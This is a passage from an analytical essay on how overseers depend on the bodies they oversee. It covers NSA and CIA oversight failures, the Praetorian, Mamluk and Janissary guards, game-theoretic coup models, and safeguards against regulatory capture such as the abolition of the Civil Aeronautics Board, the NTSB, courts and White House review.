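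Even after Hoover's death, investigators depended on the FBI for information about its own conduct. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported that the attorney general had denied it proper access to the Bureau's investigative files, so it could not promise that its findings were complete. When the Church Committee asked about the files Hoover had kept in his own office, the FBI sent it the results of an internal inquiry. Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, had destroyed his personal files after he died, so nobody can now check her testimony that the papers at his house included no official business. Time, however, reported that FBI sources were certain he had kept sensitive files on journalists and former White House aides.

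### What the surveillance court did not know

In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges review requests for surveillance in secret and usually hear only from the government. From May 2006 the court let the NSA collect records of phone calls in bulk, including those of Americans under no suspicion. The records showed which numbers had been in contact but not what people said. The court allowed the NSA to search the records only for numbers it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism.

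The NSA also kept an "alert list" of phone numbers that interested its analysts, and compared it every day with the incoming records. It told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in August 2006 that every foreign number on the list had met the required standard, and repeated similar descriptions in later reports. But only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list in January 2009 had met the standard. The court's *Order* (2009), by Judge Reggie Walton, described daily violations that had gone on for more than two years.

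The NSA said some of its staff had believed that the restrictions applied only to "archived" records, not to newly arrived ones. Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity", because the NSA decided when to archive the records and could have avoided the restrictions by waiting to archive them.

The NSA's explanation for its inaccurate reports is more believable. One of its lawyers had drafted the original description and asked colleagues to check that everything in it was true, but nobody corrected it. The lawyers and the technical staff understood some of the terms differently, and nobody fully understood the system. In April 2008, 31 analysts had searched the records without realising it, using 2,373 foreign numbers that nobody had checked against the standard. These facts suggest confusion more than a plan to deceive the court. Even an honest answer from the NSA would not have been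 enough, because the people answering did not fully understand the system.

The court could not have discovered this alone. Walton wrote that it had to "rely heavily on the government" to monitor such a large programme, and that it no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to comply. The violations came to light after Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA in January 2009 and asked follow-up questions. In its reply to the court, the U.S. government (2009) admitted the inaccuracies but asked to keep the programme, citing the repairs it had begun. Walton let the collection continue but required the NSA to get the court's approval before searching for a number, except in emergencies. The NSA also reviewed the whole system and, according to a summary of the case by Homan and Kincaid (2014), then reported several more instances of mishandled data that September.

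The second opinion concerned a different programme, run under Section 702 of the surveillance law, which lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each person. Some of this is "upstream" collection, in which the NSA intercepts internet traffic as it crosses the network. On 2 May 2011 the government told the court for the first time that the NSA was collecting whole "transactions", which could bundle a target's message with unrelated ones.

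Judge John Bates spent five months investigating the NSA's collection. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011) recounts that he sent the government two rounds of written questions, met Justice Department officials and held a hearing. The NSA manually reviewed a representative sample of what it had collected. The results showed that it was acquiring tens of thousands of entirely domestic communications, according to a summary by Georgetown Law. Bates found that the NSA's rules for handling bundled messages violated both the statute and the Constitution.

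The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse notes that Bates still approved most of what the government wanted. The NSA changed its rules within a month, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted the new version that November. The agency later deleted the upstream data it had collected under the old rules.

### Does self-reporting show that oversight works?

In the system's defense, the government itself reported these errors. Lawfare, a website on national security law, noted that Bates credited the government for disclosure while complaining of a third "substantial misrepresentation" in less than three years. In both cases the government answered the judges' questions and changed its practices. An agency that had captured the court would hardly have needed to admit anything, and Hoover's FBI was much less forthcoming with its superiors.

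This is a good argument that the court could correct an error once it knew about it, but a weaker argument that it would learn of errors promptly. The daily violations in the phone programme began in 2006, and the judges repeatedly renewed the programme on the basis of false descriptions. The number of reported errors is also weak evidence of how many went unreported. If one agency made ten errors and another made a hundred, but each reported nine, their reports would look the same to a judge with no other source of information.

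The court depended on the NSA even to learn how serious the 2011 error was, because the agency's staff examined the sample. Walton, by then the court's presiding judge, told The Washington Post in 2013 that the court lacked the capacity to investigate violations itself. The public learned of these rulings only that year, when the government began releasing them after Edward Snowden's leaks.

### The CIA and the Senate committee

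A legislature can demand original documents instead of relying on an agency's descriptions. The Senate Intelligence Committee did this in 2009, when it began a full investigation of the CIA's secret detention and interrogation of terrorism suspects. The committee had started looking into the programme after The New York Times revealed in 2007 that the agency had destroyed videotapes of interrogations.

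The CIA insisted that the committee's staff read the documents in a building the agency leased in Virginia, on computers it supplied. CIA contractors reviewed each document before releasing it. The staff eventually received more than six million pages and had their own section of the network for their work.

In 2010, staff of the Senate Intelligence Committee noticed that documents they had already seen were missing. Dianne Feinstein, the committee's chair, later told the Senate that the CIA had removed about 920 documents or pages. She said that the agency first denied it, then blamed its contractors and the White House, and then apologised. The committee could read what the CIA provided, but it could not tell what the agency had withheld or whether CIA staff were looking at its work.

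The staff also found drafts of an internal CIA review, which Feinstein said supported some of the committee's criticisms. The CIA considered the drafts privileged and suspected that the staff had obtained them through a security breach. Feinstein said the staff had found them with the search tool the CIA provided. In January 2014, CIA director John Brennan told her that CIA personnel had searched the committee's section of the network. She made the dispute public in a Senate speech that March, and Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into the committee's computers.

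The CIA's inspector general, an internal watchdog with legal access to the agency's staff and records, then investigated. He found in July 2014 that five employees (two lawyers and three computer specialists) had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. He also found that the agency had relied on inaccurate information when it asked the Justice Department to consider criminal charges against the committee's staff. Brennan apologised to the committee's leaders.

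An accountability board that Brennan appointed, led by former senator Evan Bayh, was more lenient. In January 2015 it concluded that the five had acted reasonably in response to a possible security breach, because the CIA and the committee had never clearly agreed who could search what, and it recommended no punishment. The lack of a clear agreement may excuse the five, but the committee was still at risk because it was doing confidential work on a network controlled by the agency it was investigating.

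The CIA did not capture the committee, which in December 2014 published a summary of about 500 pages accusing the agency of misleading Congress, the White House and the Justice Department about its interrogations. The CIA disputed many of the findings. The committee had obtained enough original documents to contradict the agency's account, which the surveillance court had been unable to do.

### American oversight up to 2026

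Congress has since made the surveillance court somewhat less dependent on the government. A 2015 law ended the bulk collection of phone records and provided for outside lawyers to argue before the court in important cases. When Congress renewed Section 702 in April 2024, it also allowed certain congressional leaders to attend the court's hearings. Outside lawyers can challenge the government's reasoning, but they still get most of their facts from the government.

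Unrecorded searches have also remained a problem. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in October 2025 that a filter in one database had let FBI staff find particular people's messages without the system counting this as a search. Department reviewers had learned of the filter in August 2024. By then the FBI was reporting a steep fall in searches for Americans' communications, and overseers who relied on those figures could not have known the figures were incomplete.

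Several internal checks have weakened. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency whose members can examine classified counterterrorism programmes. That left the board with one member and no quorum. Judge Walton, who wrote the 2009 order, ruled in May that two of the removals were unlawful, but an appeals court put his decision on hold. Also in May, the FBI closed an office that audited its use of surveillance powers. Trump had also dismissed many inspectors general, the kind of official who established what happened on the Senate committee's network.

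Whistleblowers can also tell overseers what an agency withholds, but the information can take months to arrive. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that a complaint an intelligence official made the previous May about Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had still not reached Congress. Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless and denied obstructing it. Congressional leaders received a heavily redacted version in February, about nine months after the official made the complaint.

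## When do guards take power from those they protect?

A ruler's armed guards can mislead the ruler, as an intelligence agency can, but they can also kill the ruler and choose the next one. Such guards usually serve themselves, so this is not capture in the strict sense. Rulers have long known the danger and have tried to keep their guards loyal by paying them well or by raising them from boyhood to depend on their master. The Praetorian Guard of Rome, the Mamluks of Egypt and the Janissaries of the Ottoman Empire show how these methods worked and why they eventually failed.

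### The Praetorian Guard

Augustus, the first Roman emperor, came to power through civil war and kept his bodyguards afterwards as a permanent force. *The Role and Character of the Praetorian Guard and the Praetorian Prefecture* (Kerr, 1991) puts its strength at nine cohorts of 500 men, though other historians think the cohorts were twice that size. The guards' main job was to deter conspiracies. In return, they served fewer years than ordinary legionaries and earned about three times as much.

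Augustus kept most of the Praetorian cohorts outside Rome. Under his successor Tiberius, their commander Sejanus moved them into one fortress on the edge of the city, where they could more easily act together.

In January 41, officers of the Praetorian Guard killed the emperor Caligula. The Senate discussed restoring the Republic, which would have had no use for an emperor's bodyguard. The guards took Caligula's uncle Claudius to their fortress, where he promised each man 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay, and the Senate accepted him as emperor. In the most famous version of the story, a guard found Claudius cowering in the palace. The historian Sandra Bingham rejects this version. She argues that Claudius and the Guard's commander both helped to bring about his accession, according to *The Praetorian Guard* (2013), BMCR's review of her book of the same name.

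Kerr calls Claudius's accession payment to the Guard "a ruinous precedent", because later emperors needed the Guard's approval. The timing made it worse, since a gift at each accession rewards guards for a change of emperor. Claudius also rewarded them for keeping him alive, by giving each man 100 sesterces on every anniversary of his accession, but the first payment was 150 times as large.

In 68 the Praetorian Guard deserted the emperor Nero after one of its commanders promised the men a large payment from Galba, a provincial governor in revolt. Galba became emperor and refused to pay, so in January 69 the Guard replaced him with Otho. Galba had also disbanded a separate force of German bodyguards that earlier emperors had kept. Cowan notes in *Grim Guardians* that even Claudius, who relied heavily on the Praetorians, had such a force.

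In AD 193, guards murdered the emperor Pertinax. The ancient historian Cassius Dio wrote that they then auctioned the empire at their fortress to a rich senator, Didius Julianus, who outbid Pertinax's father-in-law, Sulpicianus. Bingham considers the auction a myth. BMCR reports that she thinks the guards rejected Sulpicianus because of his relationship to Pertinax, not because of the money offered. They had reason to fear revenge from a man whose son-in-law they had just killed.

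Later that year Septimius Severus marched on Rome with a frontier army, dismissed all the Guard's members and replaced them with his own soldiers. Constantine disbanded the Guard for good in 312, after it had fought for his rival Maxentius.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

Muslim rulers tried to control their soldiers' upbringing as well as their pay. *Military Slavery in the Islamic World* (Amitai, 2009) traces the practice of building armies around slave soldiers to the early ninth century. One early regiment helped its owner, al-Mu'tasim, become caliph, and he built a new capital at Samarra to house his slave soldiers. Amitai recounts that in 861 some of them joined a successful plot to kill a later caliph, al-Mutawakkil, because they thought his policies were hostile to them.

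In thirteenth-century Egypt, sultans and senior officers bought boys called mamluks (the word means "owned"), most of them Turks from the steppes of Central Asia. Their masters converted them to Islam, trained them in barracks and later freed them. A mamluk had no family in Egypt and owed his career to his master, whom he often called father.

A mamluk was loyal to the man who had bought him, and that loyalty did not pass automatically to the man's heir. The historian David Ayalon stressed the strong bond among mamluks who had served the same master. When the master died, his son inherited expert soldiers who trusted one another more than they trusted him and who were hard to replace. *The Strategic Rationale for Military Slavery* argues that military slaves gained a political power base because armies depended on them.

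Sultan al-Salih Ayyub, who had acquired about a thousand mamluks, died in November 1249, while a French crusading army was invading Egypt. His mamluks helped defeat the invaders, and the Egyptians captured King Louis IX in April 1250. Al-Salih's son Turanshah, the new sultan, favoured his own followers over his father's men. Early in May a group of mamluks killed him. One of their commanders, Aybak, became sultan that summer, and mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

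The new rulers then had trouble controlling their own guards. Petry (1999), in *"Quis Custodiet Custodes?" Revisited*, studied chronicles of crime in Cairo between 1468 and 1516 and found that officials responsible for public order were causing disorder. In 1507, for example, three recruits stabbed a veteran to death because they wanted the income from his land. When the veteran was ill, the sultan had told them to wait for him to die, but he recovered. After the murder, the sultan gave the income to other soldiers.

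Sultans did punish violence that threatened them. In 1470 Sultan Qaytbay ordered a soldier cut in half for shooting a member of a rival faction, because the shooting might have set off a riot. Petry thinks Qaytbay was less concerned about the murder of a judge the year before. The chroniclers had their own biases and chose which crimes to record, so we cannot tell from these cases how common such violence was.

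### The Janissaries

The Ottoman sultans recruited their Janissaries, an elite infantry corps, by taking boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans. The boys became Muslims and trained for the sultan's service. For a long time, the sultans restricted Janissaries' freedom to marry or practise a trade, so that they would have no family or business to put before their duty.

These restrictions broke down during the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Janissaries married, enrolled their sons and worked as craftsmen and traders in Istanbul, partly because their pay lost value. Regimental endowments lent money, which gave each regiment's members a shared financial interest. The corps grew to around 50,000 men in the later seventeenth century and more than 100,000 by the early nineteenth. Its members' close ties to the city's artisans made it much harder for a sultan to reform.

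Osman II blamed the Janissaries for a disappointing campaign against Poland in 1621. The next year he announced a pilgrimage to Mecca, and his soldiers suspected he really meant to raise a new army in the provinces to replace them. They put his uncle back on the throne, and Osman's captors strangled him at age 17.

The Ottoman sultan Selim III created a new army, trained and dressed in the European style. *Crisis and Rebellion in the Ottoman Empire* describes how his reign ended in May 1807. On 25 May, auxiliary troops in the fortresses along the Bosphorus heard that they would have to wear the new army's uniforms. They murdered a commander and marched into Istanbul, and other soldiers and civilians joined them on the way. On 29 May, a new sultan replaced Selim.

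Mahmud II came to the throne in 1808 and waited 18 years before he confronted the Janissaries. In that time he placed his supporters in key posts and won over the artillery and the leading religious scholars. When the Janissaries rebelled against another new force in June 1826, his gunners shelled their barracks. His men killed thousands of Janissaries, and Mahmud abolished the corps.

Some historians think these revolts did more than defend the soldiers' privileges. Baki Tezcan has argued that the Janissaries became a real check on the sultan's power, with support from many ordinary people in Istanbul. If he is right, Mahmud removed a check on his own power as well as an unreliable army.

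### The guardianship dilemma

A ruler could avoid the guardianship dilemma by keeping his army too weak to remove him, but that army might lose to an outside enemy. The usual conclusion is that rulers are most at risk of a coup when an outside threat forces them to strengthen their armies.

*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that this reasoning overlooks the enemy that is still there after a coup. The plotters have to defeat that enemy themselves to enjoy power, so a grave threat can make an army more loyal.

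Their mathematical model has a ruler, a general and an outside enemy, foreign or domestic. A force's chance of beating another is its share of their combined strength. If the ruler's palace defences have a strength of 1 and the general's army has a strength of 4, a coup would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Suppose supreme power is worth 1 to the general, his present position 0.4, and death or prison 0. Attempting a coup subtracts 0.1 from the value he gets, whether or not it succeeds.

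The enemy, whose strength is T, attacks after the general has made his choice. If he is still in command, he wins with a probability of 4/(4 + T). His two options are therefore worth:

loyalty = 0.4 × 4/(4 + T)

coup = 0.8 × 4/(4 + T) − 0.1

| Enemy's strength (T) | Chance of beating it | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 25% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
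| 36 | 10% | 0.04 | −0.02 |

The general stays loyal if the enemy's strength is at least 12. Against a stronger enemy he will probably not live to enjoy the throne, but a coup still costs him as much. In general, if S is the army's strength (its resources multiplied by the general's competence), b the value of his present position and c the cost of a coup, he is loyal when

T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)]

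With the numbers above, this is 40 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 12.

The formula also shows how a ruler can keep the general loyal when the threat is smaller. If he loses 0.2 by attempting a coup, instead of 0.1, an enemy of strength 4 is enough to keep him loyal. If his present position is worth 0.7, he is loyal whatever the threat, which is what Roman emperors hoped to achieve with high pay. The ruler can also weaken the army. Against an enemy of strength 4, an army of strength 2 will not rebel, but its chance of defeating that enemy falls from 50 per cent to 33. The ruler accepts this because the stronger army would rebel and overthrow her four times out of five.

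In the model, a ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always prevent a coup. Coups happen only when the general knows more about the enemy than she does. If she expects an enemy of strength 12 and gives the general an army of strength 4, but he knows the enemy's strength is only 1, he will rebel. If she instead underestimates the enemy and provides an army of strength 2 against an enemy of strength 12, the general is loyal but has only a 14 per cent chance of winning. Rulers often rely on their armies to tell them how dangerous the enemy is, much as safety regulators rely on companies for information.

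The Mamluks fit this model well. They fought for al-Salih's family while the crusaders were in Egypt and killed Turanshah within weeks of capturing the French king. Ten years later a Mamluk sultan, Qutuz, defeated a Mongol army at Ain Jalut in Palestine, and a group of his officers murdered him on the way home. The killing of Osman II fits too, since it followed a peace agreement with Poland.

Other cases fit the model badly. The Ottoman Empire was at war with Russia and Britain when soldiers deposed Selim III. In January 69 the Praetorians replaced Galba with Otho, although an army on the Rhine had already declared Vitellius emperor. That army defeated Otho three months later, and Vitellius dismissed the guards who had supported Otho. The Praetorians may have underestimated the danger, but McMahon and Slantchev assume in their model that guards judge threats better than their ruler does.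 They also mention that Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970 while it faced Israel. They use Syria to show that threats outlast coups, but the case also suggests that a serious enemy often fails to deter plotters.

The modern evidence is mixed in other ways. Two cited studies found fewer coups during wars and international crises, as the model predicts. But soldiers at the front also have fewer opportunities to march on the capital, which could also explain the finding.

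McMahon and Slantchev used Iraqi records to test a different prediction. In their model, a ruler always wants the most competent general and controls him by limiting his resources. Other scholars expect dictators to prefer loyal but mediocre generals once a war is over. Of 27 senior commanders at the end of the Iran-Iraq War in 1988, 19 kept their posts or were promoted over roughly the next two years. Two had died, two had retired, and the fate of the other four is unknown. This suggests that Saddam Hussein did not purge his proven generals, though one country's high command is a small sample.

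### When guards stand aside

Guards can also betray a ruler without attacking him, by declining to put down an uprising. Paine (2022) argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that this is the main reason dictators fear competent armies, which often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the old ruler. In his model, a competent army is loyal only when the rebels are radical enough to threaten everyone in the regime, including officers.

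This changes which threats count as grave. In the example above, a loyal general who faces an enemy of strength 12 can expect a payoff of only 0.1. If that enemy would let him keep a post worth 0.3, he does better by standing aside, no matter how dangerous the enemy is to the ruler.

The Praetorians' desertion of Nero in 68 fits Paine's argument closely. They had no reason to think Galba would abolish the Guard, and they expected him to pay them. In 193 they abandoned Didius Julianus as Severus approached, but they misjudged Severus, who dismissed them. Their last battle, in 312, also fits. A rival emperor had tried to reduce the Guard a few years before Constantine invaded, so the guards had reason to believe that they would not survive a defeat for Maxentius. The Mamluks fought the Mongols, who had destroyed Baghdad in 1258 and could be expected to show them little mercy.

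The argument applies less well to the revolts of 1250, 1622 and 1807. In all three, soldiers turned on a ruler who seemed likely to replace them or reduce their standing, and no outside movement was offering them better terms.

### Sharing power

Roman emperors tried to buy loyalty. *Guarding the Guardians* (Guimaraes and Sheedy, 2015) uses an economic model to show why money may not be enough. In the model, everyone starts out equal, and those in power decide who shares it and who gets what. Any group can rebel, including some of those in power, and those in power can defend the existing arrangement.

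Suppose the group in power promises not to seize investors' property. Once people have invested, the group would gain by breaking its promise, and its members are tempted to overthrow the arrangement they made. Paying some people more to defend it means taking money from others, who then have more reason to rebel. In the economists' words, transfers "can only redistribute disgruntlement". Admitting more people to power works better, because more people would then lose their position in a rebellion and so be willing to resist one. But the rulers must give each new member the same rewards as the others, so they share power with fewer people than would be best for the economy as a whole.

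Rome's payments to the Guard illustrate the problem with transfers. They did nothing for the frontier legions, which were larger and worse paid, and which marched on Rome in 69 and 193 to install their own commanders. The Janissaries may be an example of power-sharing, if Tezcan is right that they and their allies in the city limited what a sultan could do. But they also used that influence to block military reforms.

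Power-sharing may work best between people who already trust one another. Meng and Paine's *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* finds that regimes founded by rebels usually last a long time, and attributes this to rebel leaders sharing power with the commanders who fought beside them. The Mamluk case partly supports this. The Mamluks had trained and fought together, and their regime lasted 267 years, but rivals deposed or murdered many of its sultans. Sharing power among the commanders seems to have protected the regime better than it protected individual sultans.

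Guimaraes and Sheedy's model is a poor guide to when a palace guard will rebel. Nobody in it starts with a special ability to fight, whereas the Praetorians had a fortress beside the capital. In the model, the threat of rebellion shapes the outcome, but no rebellion takes place. The model is more useful for explaining why a ruler might accept permanent limits on his own power.

### The guards who did not rebel

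Kerr considers the Praetorian Guard's reputation for killing emperors unfair for the period up to AD 69, and writes of "a hundred years of fidelity" interrupted by a few incidents. The Guard helped to crush major conspiracies in 48 and 65. Some officers joined the plots of 41 and 65, but most of the ordinary guards had no part in them.

Any list of coups is biased because historians write more about armies that overthrow rulers than about armies that guard them for decades. How large the danger looks also depends on which changes of leader are counted. McMahon and Slantchev cite research showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. But the 260 coups between 1919 and 2004 made up only about 9 per cent of all changes of leader.

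The risk of an Ottoman sultan being deposed by an uprising looks low when measured per year but high when measured per reign. *Crisis and Rebellion in the Ottoman Empire* lists 19 uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1826, six of which deposed a sultan. That is an average of one deposition every 34 years, and there were no uprisings between 1740 and 1807. But only 16 reigns fell wholly or partly between 1622 and 1826, so uprisings ended more than a third of them. Janissaries did not lead every uprising, and in 1632 they sided with the sultan against rebellious cavalry.

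Hostile writers have added to the bias. Much of what we know about the Praetorians comes from Roman senators, who had good reason to resent them. After 1826, defending the Janissaries was dangerous in the Ottoman Empire, and official accounts presented their destruction as a service to Islam and the state.

However, guards may be disloyal even if they never rebel, because a ruler who fears them may give them what they want before they have to. In 1510 a servant of Tumanbay, a popular commander and the Egyptian sultan's nephew, killed an apprentice. The sultan passed the case to a judge who owed him his post, and the judge suspended it. Petry explains that the sultan depended on his nephew's loyalty and could not risk offending him.

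## Which safeguards against capture have worked?

A legislature can close a captured agency by passing a law, whereas sultans who distrusted their guards could rarely remove them safely. The US Congress did this to the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), which from 1938 decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Carpenter and Moss think the CAB comes closer than any other American agency to meeting their three-part test for capture. Its closure in 1985 is the best evidence that abolition can work as a remedy.

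### The end of the Civil Aeronautics Board

The airlines' trade association lobbied for the 1938 law that set up airline regulation. The law gave existing airlines permanent rights to their routes and required newcomers to prove that the public needed their service. Between 1950 and 1974 the Civil Aeronautics Board received 79 applications from outside companies to start scheduled domestic services, and approved none. In 1967 World Airways, a charter company, applied to fly between New York and California for much less than the established airlines charged. The Board ignored the application for six years and then dismissed it as out of date.

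The Board had no power over airlines that flew within a single state, so critics could compare their fares with those the Board regulated. In 1974 a passenger paid $18.75 to fly the 338 miles between Los Angeles and San Francisco, and $41.67 to fly the 399 miles between Boston and Washington. The Board's defenders attributed California's low fares to good weather and heavy traffic, but fares within Texas were low too.

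Senator Edward Kennedy publicised these comparisons at hearings in early 1975. Donald Baker, an official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, testified that regulatory agencies had generally been "influenced heavily by the people they were supposed to regulate". He was speaking of agencies in general, so his testimony doesn't show what the airlines had done to the Board. The Board's protection brought the airlines extra revenue but had not made them rich. Because they couldn't compete on price, they competed by adding flights, and spent much of that revenue on flying half-empty aircraft.

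President Carter made the economist Alfred Kahn chairman of the Board in 1977. The Board had begun to approve discount fares under Kahn's predecessor, and Kahn went much further, letting airlines cut prices and enter one another's routes. Traffic and profits rose in 1978, which weakened the airlines' argument that competition would ruin them. That October Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act. The Act ended the Board's control of routes in 1981 and of fares a year later, and closed the Board at the start of 1985. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston estimated in 1986 that deregulation was worth about $6 billion a year to travellers, in 1977 dollars.

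### Abolish or repair?

Stigler and many of his followers moved quickly from finding capture to arguing for deregulation. Carpenter and Moss give a later example, a 2002 article by the economist Simeon Djankov and colleagues on the rules for starting a business in different countries. It considered only two kinds of regulation, one that serves the public and one that serves insiders, and found that the evidence fitted the second. Djankov and his World Bank colleagues then set up a programme that encouraged governments to cut such rules. Carpenter and Moss object that most regulation falls between the two kinds, and that where capture is weak, regulation should be repaired rather than abolished.

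The CAB case supports abolishing a captured regulator only where the control itself does little good. Airlines can compete on price without a board to supervise them, so the Board's control of fares and routes would have had few benefits even without capture. Aircraft safety is different, and Congress left safety regulation with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Even this abolition had a drawback, because the Transportation Department took over the review of airline mergers and in 1986 approved two that the Justice Department opposed. Each combined the two main airlines at a large airport: Northwest and Republic in Minneapolis, and TWA and Ozark in St Louis.

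Kahn's chairmanship is also evidence that a captured agency can be reformed, because he reversed the Board's policy before Congress changed the law. A later chairman could have restored the old policy, but abolishing the Board made that much harder. Reorganising an agency may achieve less than either changing its policy or abolishing it, as the break-up of the Minerals Management Service suggests.

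### Advocates for the public

A legislature can pay someone to represent customers, who individually have too little at stake to fight a company. Daniel Schwarcz studied such programmes in insurance regulation for the 2014 volume. According to Moss and Carpenter's summary of his findings in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the programmes work best when the representatives share a clear purpose and have both expertise and legitimacy.

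California has one of the strongest systems for funding consumer advocates. In 1988 its voters passed Proposition 103, which required insurers to get approval before changing car and home insurance rates. Anyone may challenge a proposed rate, and the insurer pays the costs of challengers who contribute substantially to the decision. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, calculated that average spending on car insurance fell slightly in California between 1989 and 2010 while rising by more than 40 per cent nationally. However, Proposition 103 also ordered an immediate rate cut and gave the state power to reject increases, so the advocates deserve only part of the credit.

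Insurers complain that challenges delay price increases they need. In 2023 State Farm stopped selling new home policies in California, citing building costs and the risk of catastrophes. Advocates who keep prices too low may therefore make insurance harder to buy. Advocates who depend on fees from challenges also have a reason to keep bringing them.

Publicity can partly substitute for a paid advocate. Congress passed the Superfund law on toxic waste in 1980, over the chemical industry's objections, after news coverage of Love Canal, a neighbourhood built on a chemical dump. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that mine safety regulators became more aggressive after highly publicised disasters. But publicity usually comes after the harm and soon fades, whereas a permanent advocate can attend the routine hearings between crises.

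### Courts

Elizabeth Magill argues in the 2014 volume that courts can strike down the decisions of captured agencies. Federal judges have lifetime tenure and little to gain from any one industry, and they must hear weak parties as well as strong ones.

The fight over airbags shows how a lawsuit can serve as a safeguard against capture. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration cancelled a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Carmakers had opposed such requirements for more than a decade. Insurance companies, which pay for injuries, sued the agency. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted arbitrarily, mainly because it had never explained why it did not simply require airbags. The Court said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against airbags. The agency issued a new rule in 1984, and in 1991 Congress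 made airbags compulsory. The agency later estimated that frontal airbags had saved more than 50,000 lives by 2017.

The judges asked only whether the agency had good reasons for its decision, not whether carmakers had captured it. That is much easier to establish than an industry's intent. But the case needed a plaintiff with money and a strong interest in road safety, and most captured decisions will not have a comparable plaintiff. Courts also act only after a decision is made, and industries can use them too, as the railroads did against the Interstate Commerce Commission in the 1890s.

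### Review by the White House

Since 1981 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office, has compared the costs and benefits of major rules before agencies issue them. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz argue that this limits capture. OIRA reviews rules for many industries, so no single industry can easily dominate it, and an agency that favours one company has to defend its figures to outsiders.

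Cost-benefit analysis helped remove lead from American petrol. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits on lead, as some refiners wanted. Economists at the Environmental Protection Agency then calculated that a deep cut would bring benefits several times its cost, mainly through healthier children and lower car repair bills. In 1985 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in leaded petrol by about 90 per cent.

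Review can also help an industry, as it did when oil companies resisted the Minerals Management Service's plan to require more accident reports. A rule's costs tend to look more certain than its benefits, because companies know what it will cost them but nobody can say exactly how many disasters it will prevent. OIRA mostly examines rules that agencies propose, which gives a company a second chance to weaken a strict rule but does nothing when an agency fails to write one. Livermore and Revesz want OIRA to review such inaction too, and agencies to re-examine old rules, so that a company would have to maintain its influence for years to keep a favourable one.

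### Separate accident investigators

A regulator that investigates an accident may have to admit that its own rules were at fault. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over air accident investigations from the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1967, and a 1974 law made it fully independent of the Transportation Department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot issue rules or fines.

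In 1988, after a fire in an airliner's cargo hold, the NTSB urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and extinguishers in such holds. The FAA declined, saying the cost would exceed the benefit. In May 1996 a cargo fire brought down a ValuJet airliner in Florida and killed all 110 people on board. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to require the equipment as one of the causes, and in 1998 the FAA required it.

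The NTSB had identified the danger eight years before the crash, and it could say publicly that the FAA was partly to blame. An investigator inside the FAA would have found that much harder. But the NTSB could not make the FAA act in time. Regulators and companies eventually adopt more than 80 per cent of the NTSB's recommendations, though that figure overstates its influence if it avoids recommending things they are sure to refuse. Adoption can also take decades. The NTSB began calling for automatic braking systems on trains around 1970, and American railways did not finish installing the systems Congress had required until 2020.

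The NTSB also depends on industry for information. Its staff of about 400 cannot know every aircraft, so it invites manufacturers and airlines to help gather the facts but not write the conclusions. A company that expects lawsuits has a reason to steer the investigation away from itself. This is still safer than the kind of delegation Boeing had, because the NTSB does not need the company's cooperation to keep an industry running. Several parties with conflicting interests also usually take part, which adds to the safety.

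### The dismissal of the inspectors general

Overseers may keep quiet about an unwelcome finding if they could lose their jobs for reporting it. By law, a US president must give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a government department.

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general without notice. According to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*, each received the same two-sentence email, which blamed "changing priorities". Eight of them sued. That September Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, Government Executive (2025) reported, but she refused to reinstate them. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, she reasoned that the president could give the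 required notice and lawfully remove them again 30 days later. She put off deciding whether they were owed back pay, and the case was still open in July 2026.

Supporters of the dismissals think Congress had no right to impose even these conditions. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, argued in a brief that presidents may normally remove their appointees at will and that the exceptions do not cover inspectors general. The conditions were a modest safeguard, meant to make a president explain himself before the inspector left. They failed because breaking them had no immediate consequence.

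### Trump v. Slaughter

Members of many American commissions had stronger protection. A president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members without alleging any of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction was unconstitutional, overruling a 1935 precedent.

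Chief Justice John Roberts argued that people should know whom to blame when officials use power badly, and that they can vote out a president but not a commissioner. He also denied that protected commissioners are free of political influence, arguing that an agency that does not answer to the president will answer more to Congress. An industry trying to capture an agency may find it easier to win over a few members of a congressional committee than a president elected by the whole country. The railroads may have reasoned this way in 1950, when they helped defeat President Truman's plan for a stronger chairman at the Interstate Commerce Commission.

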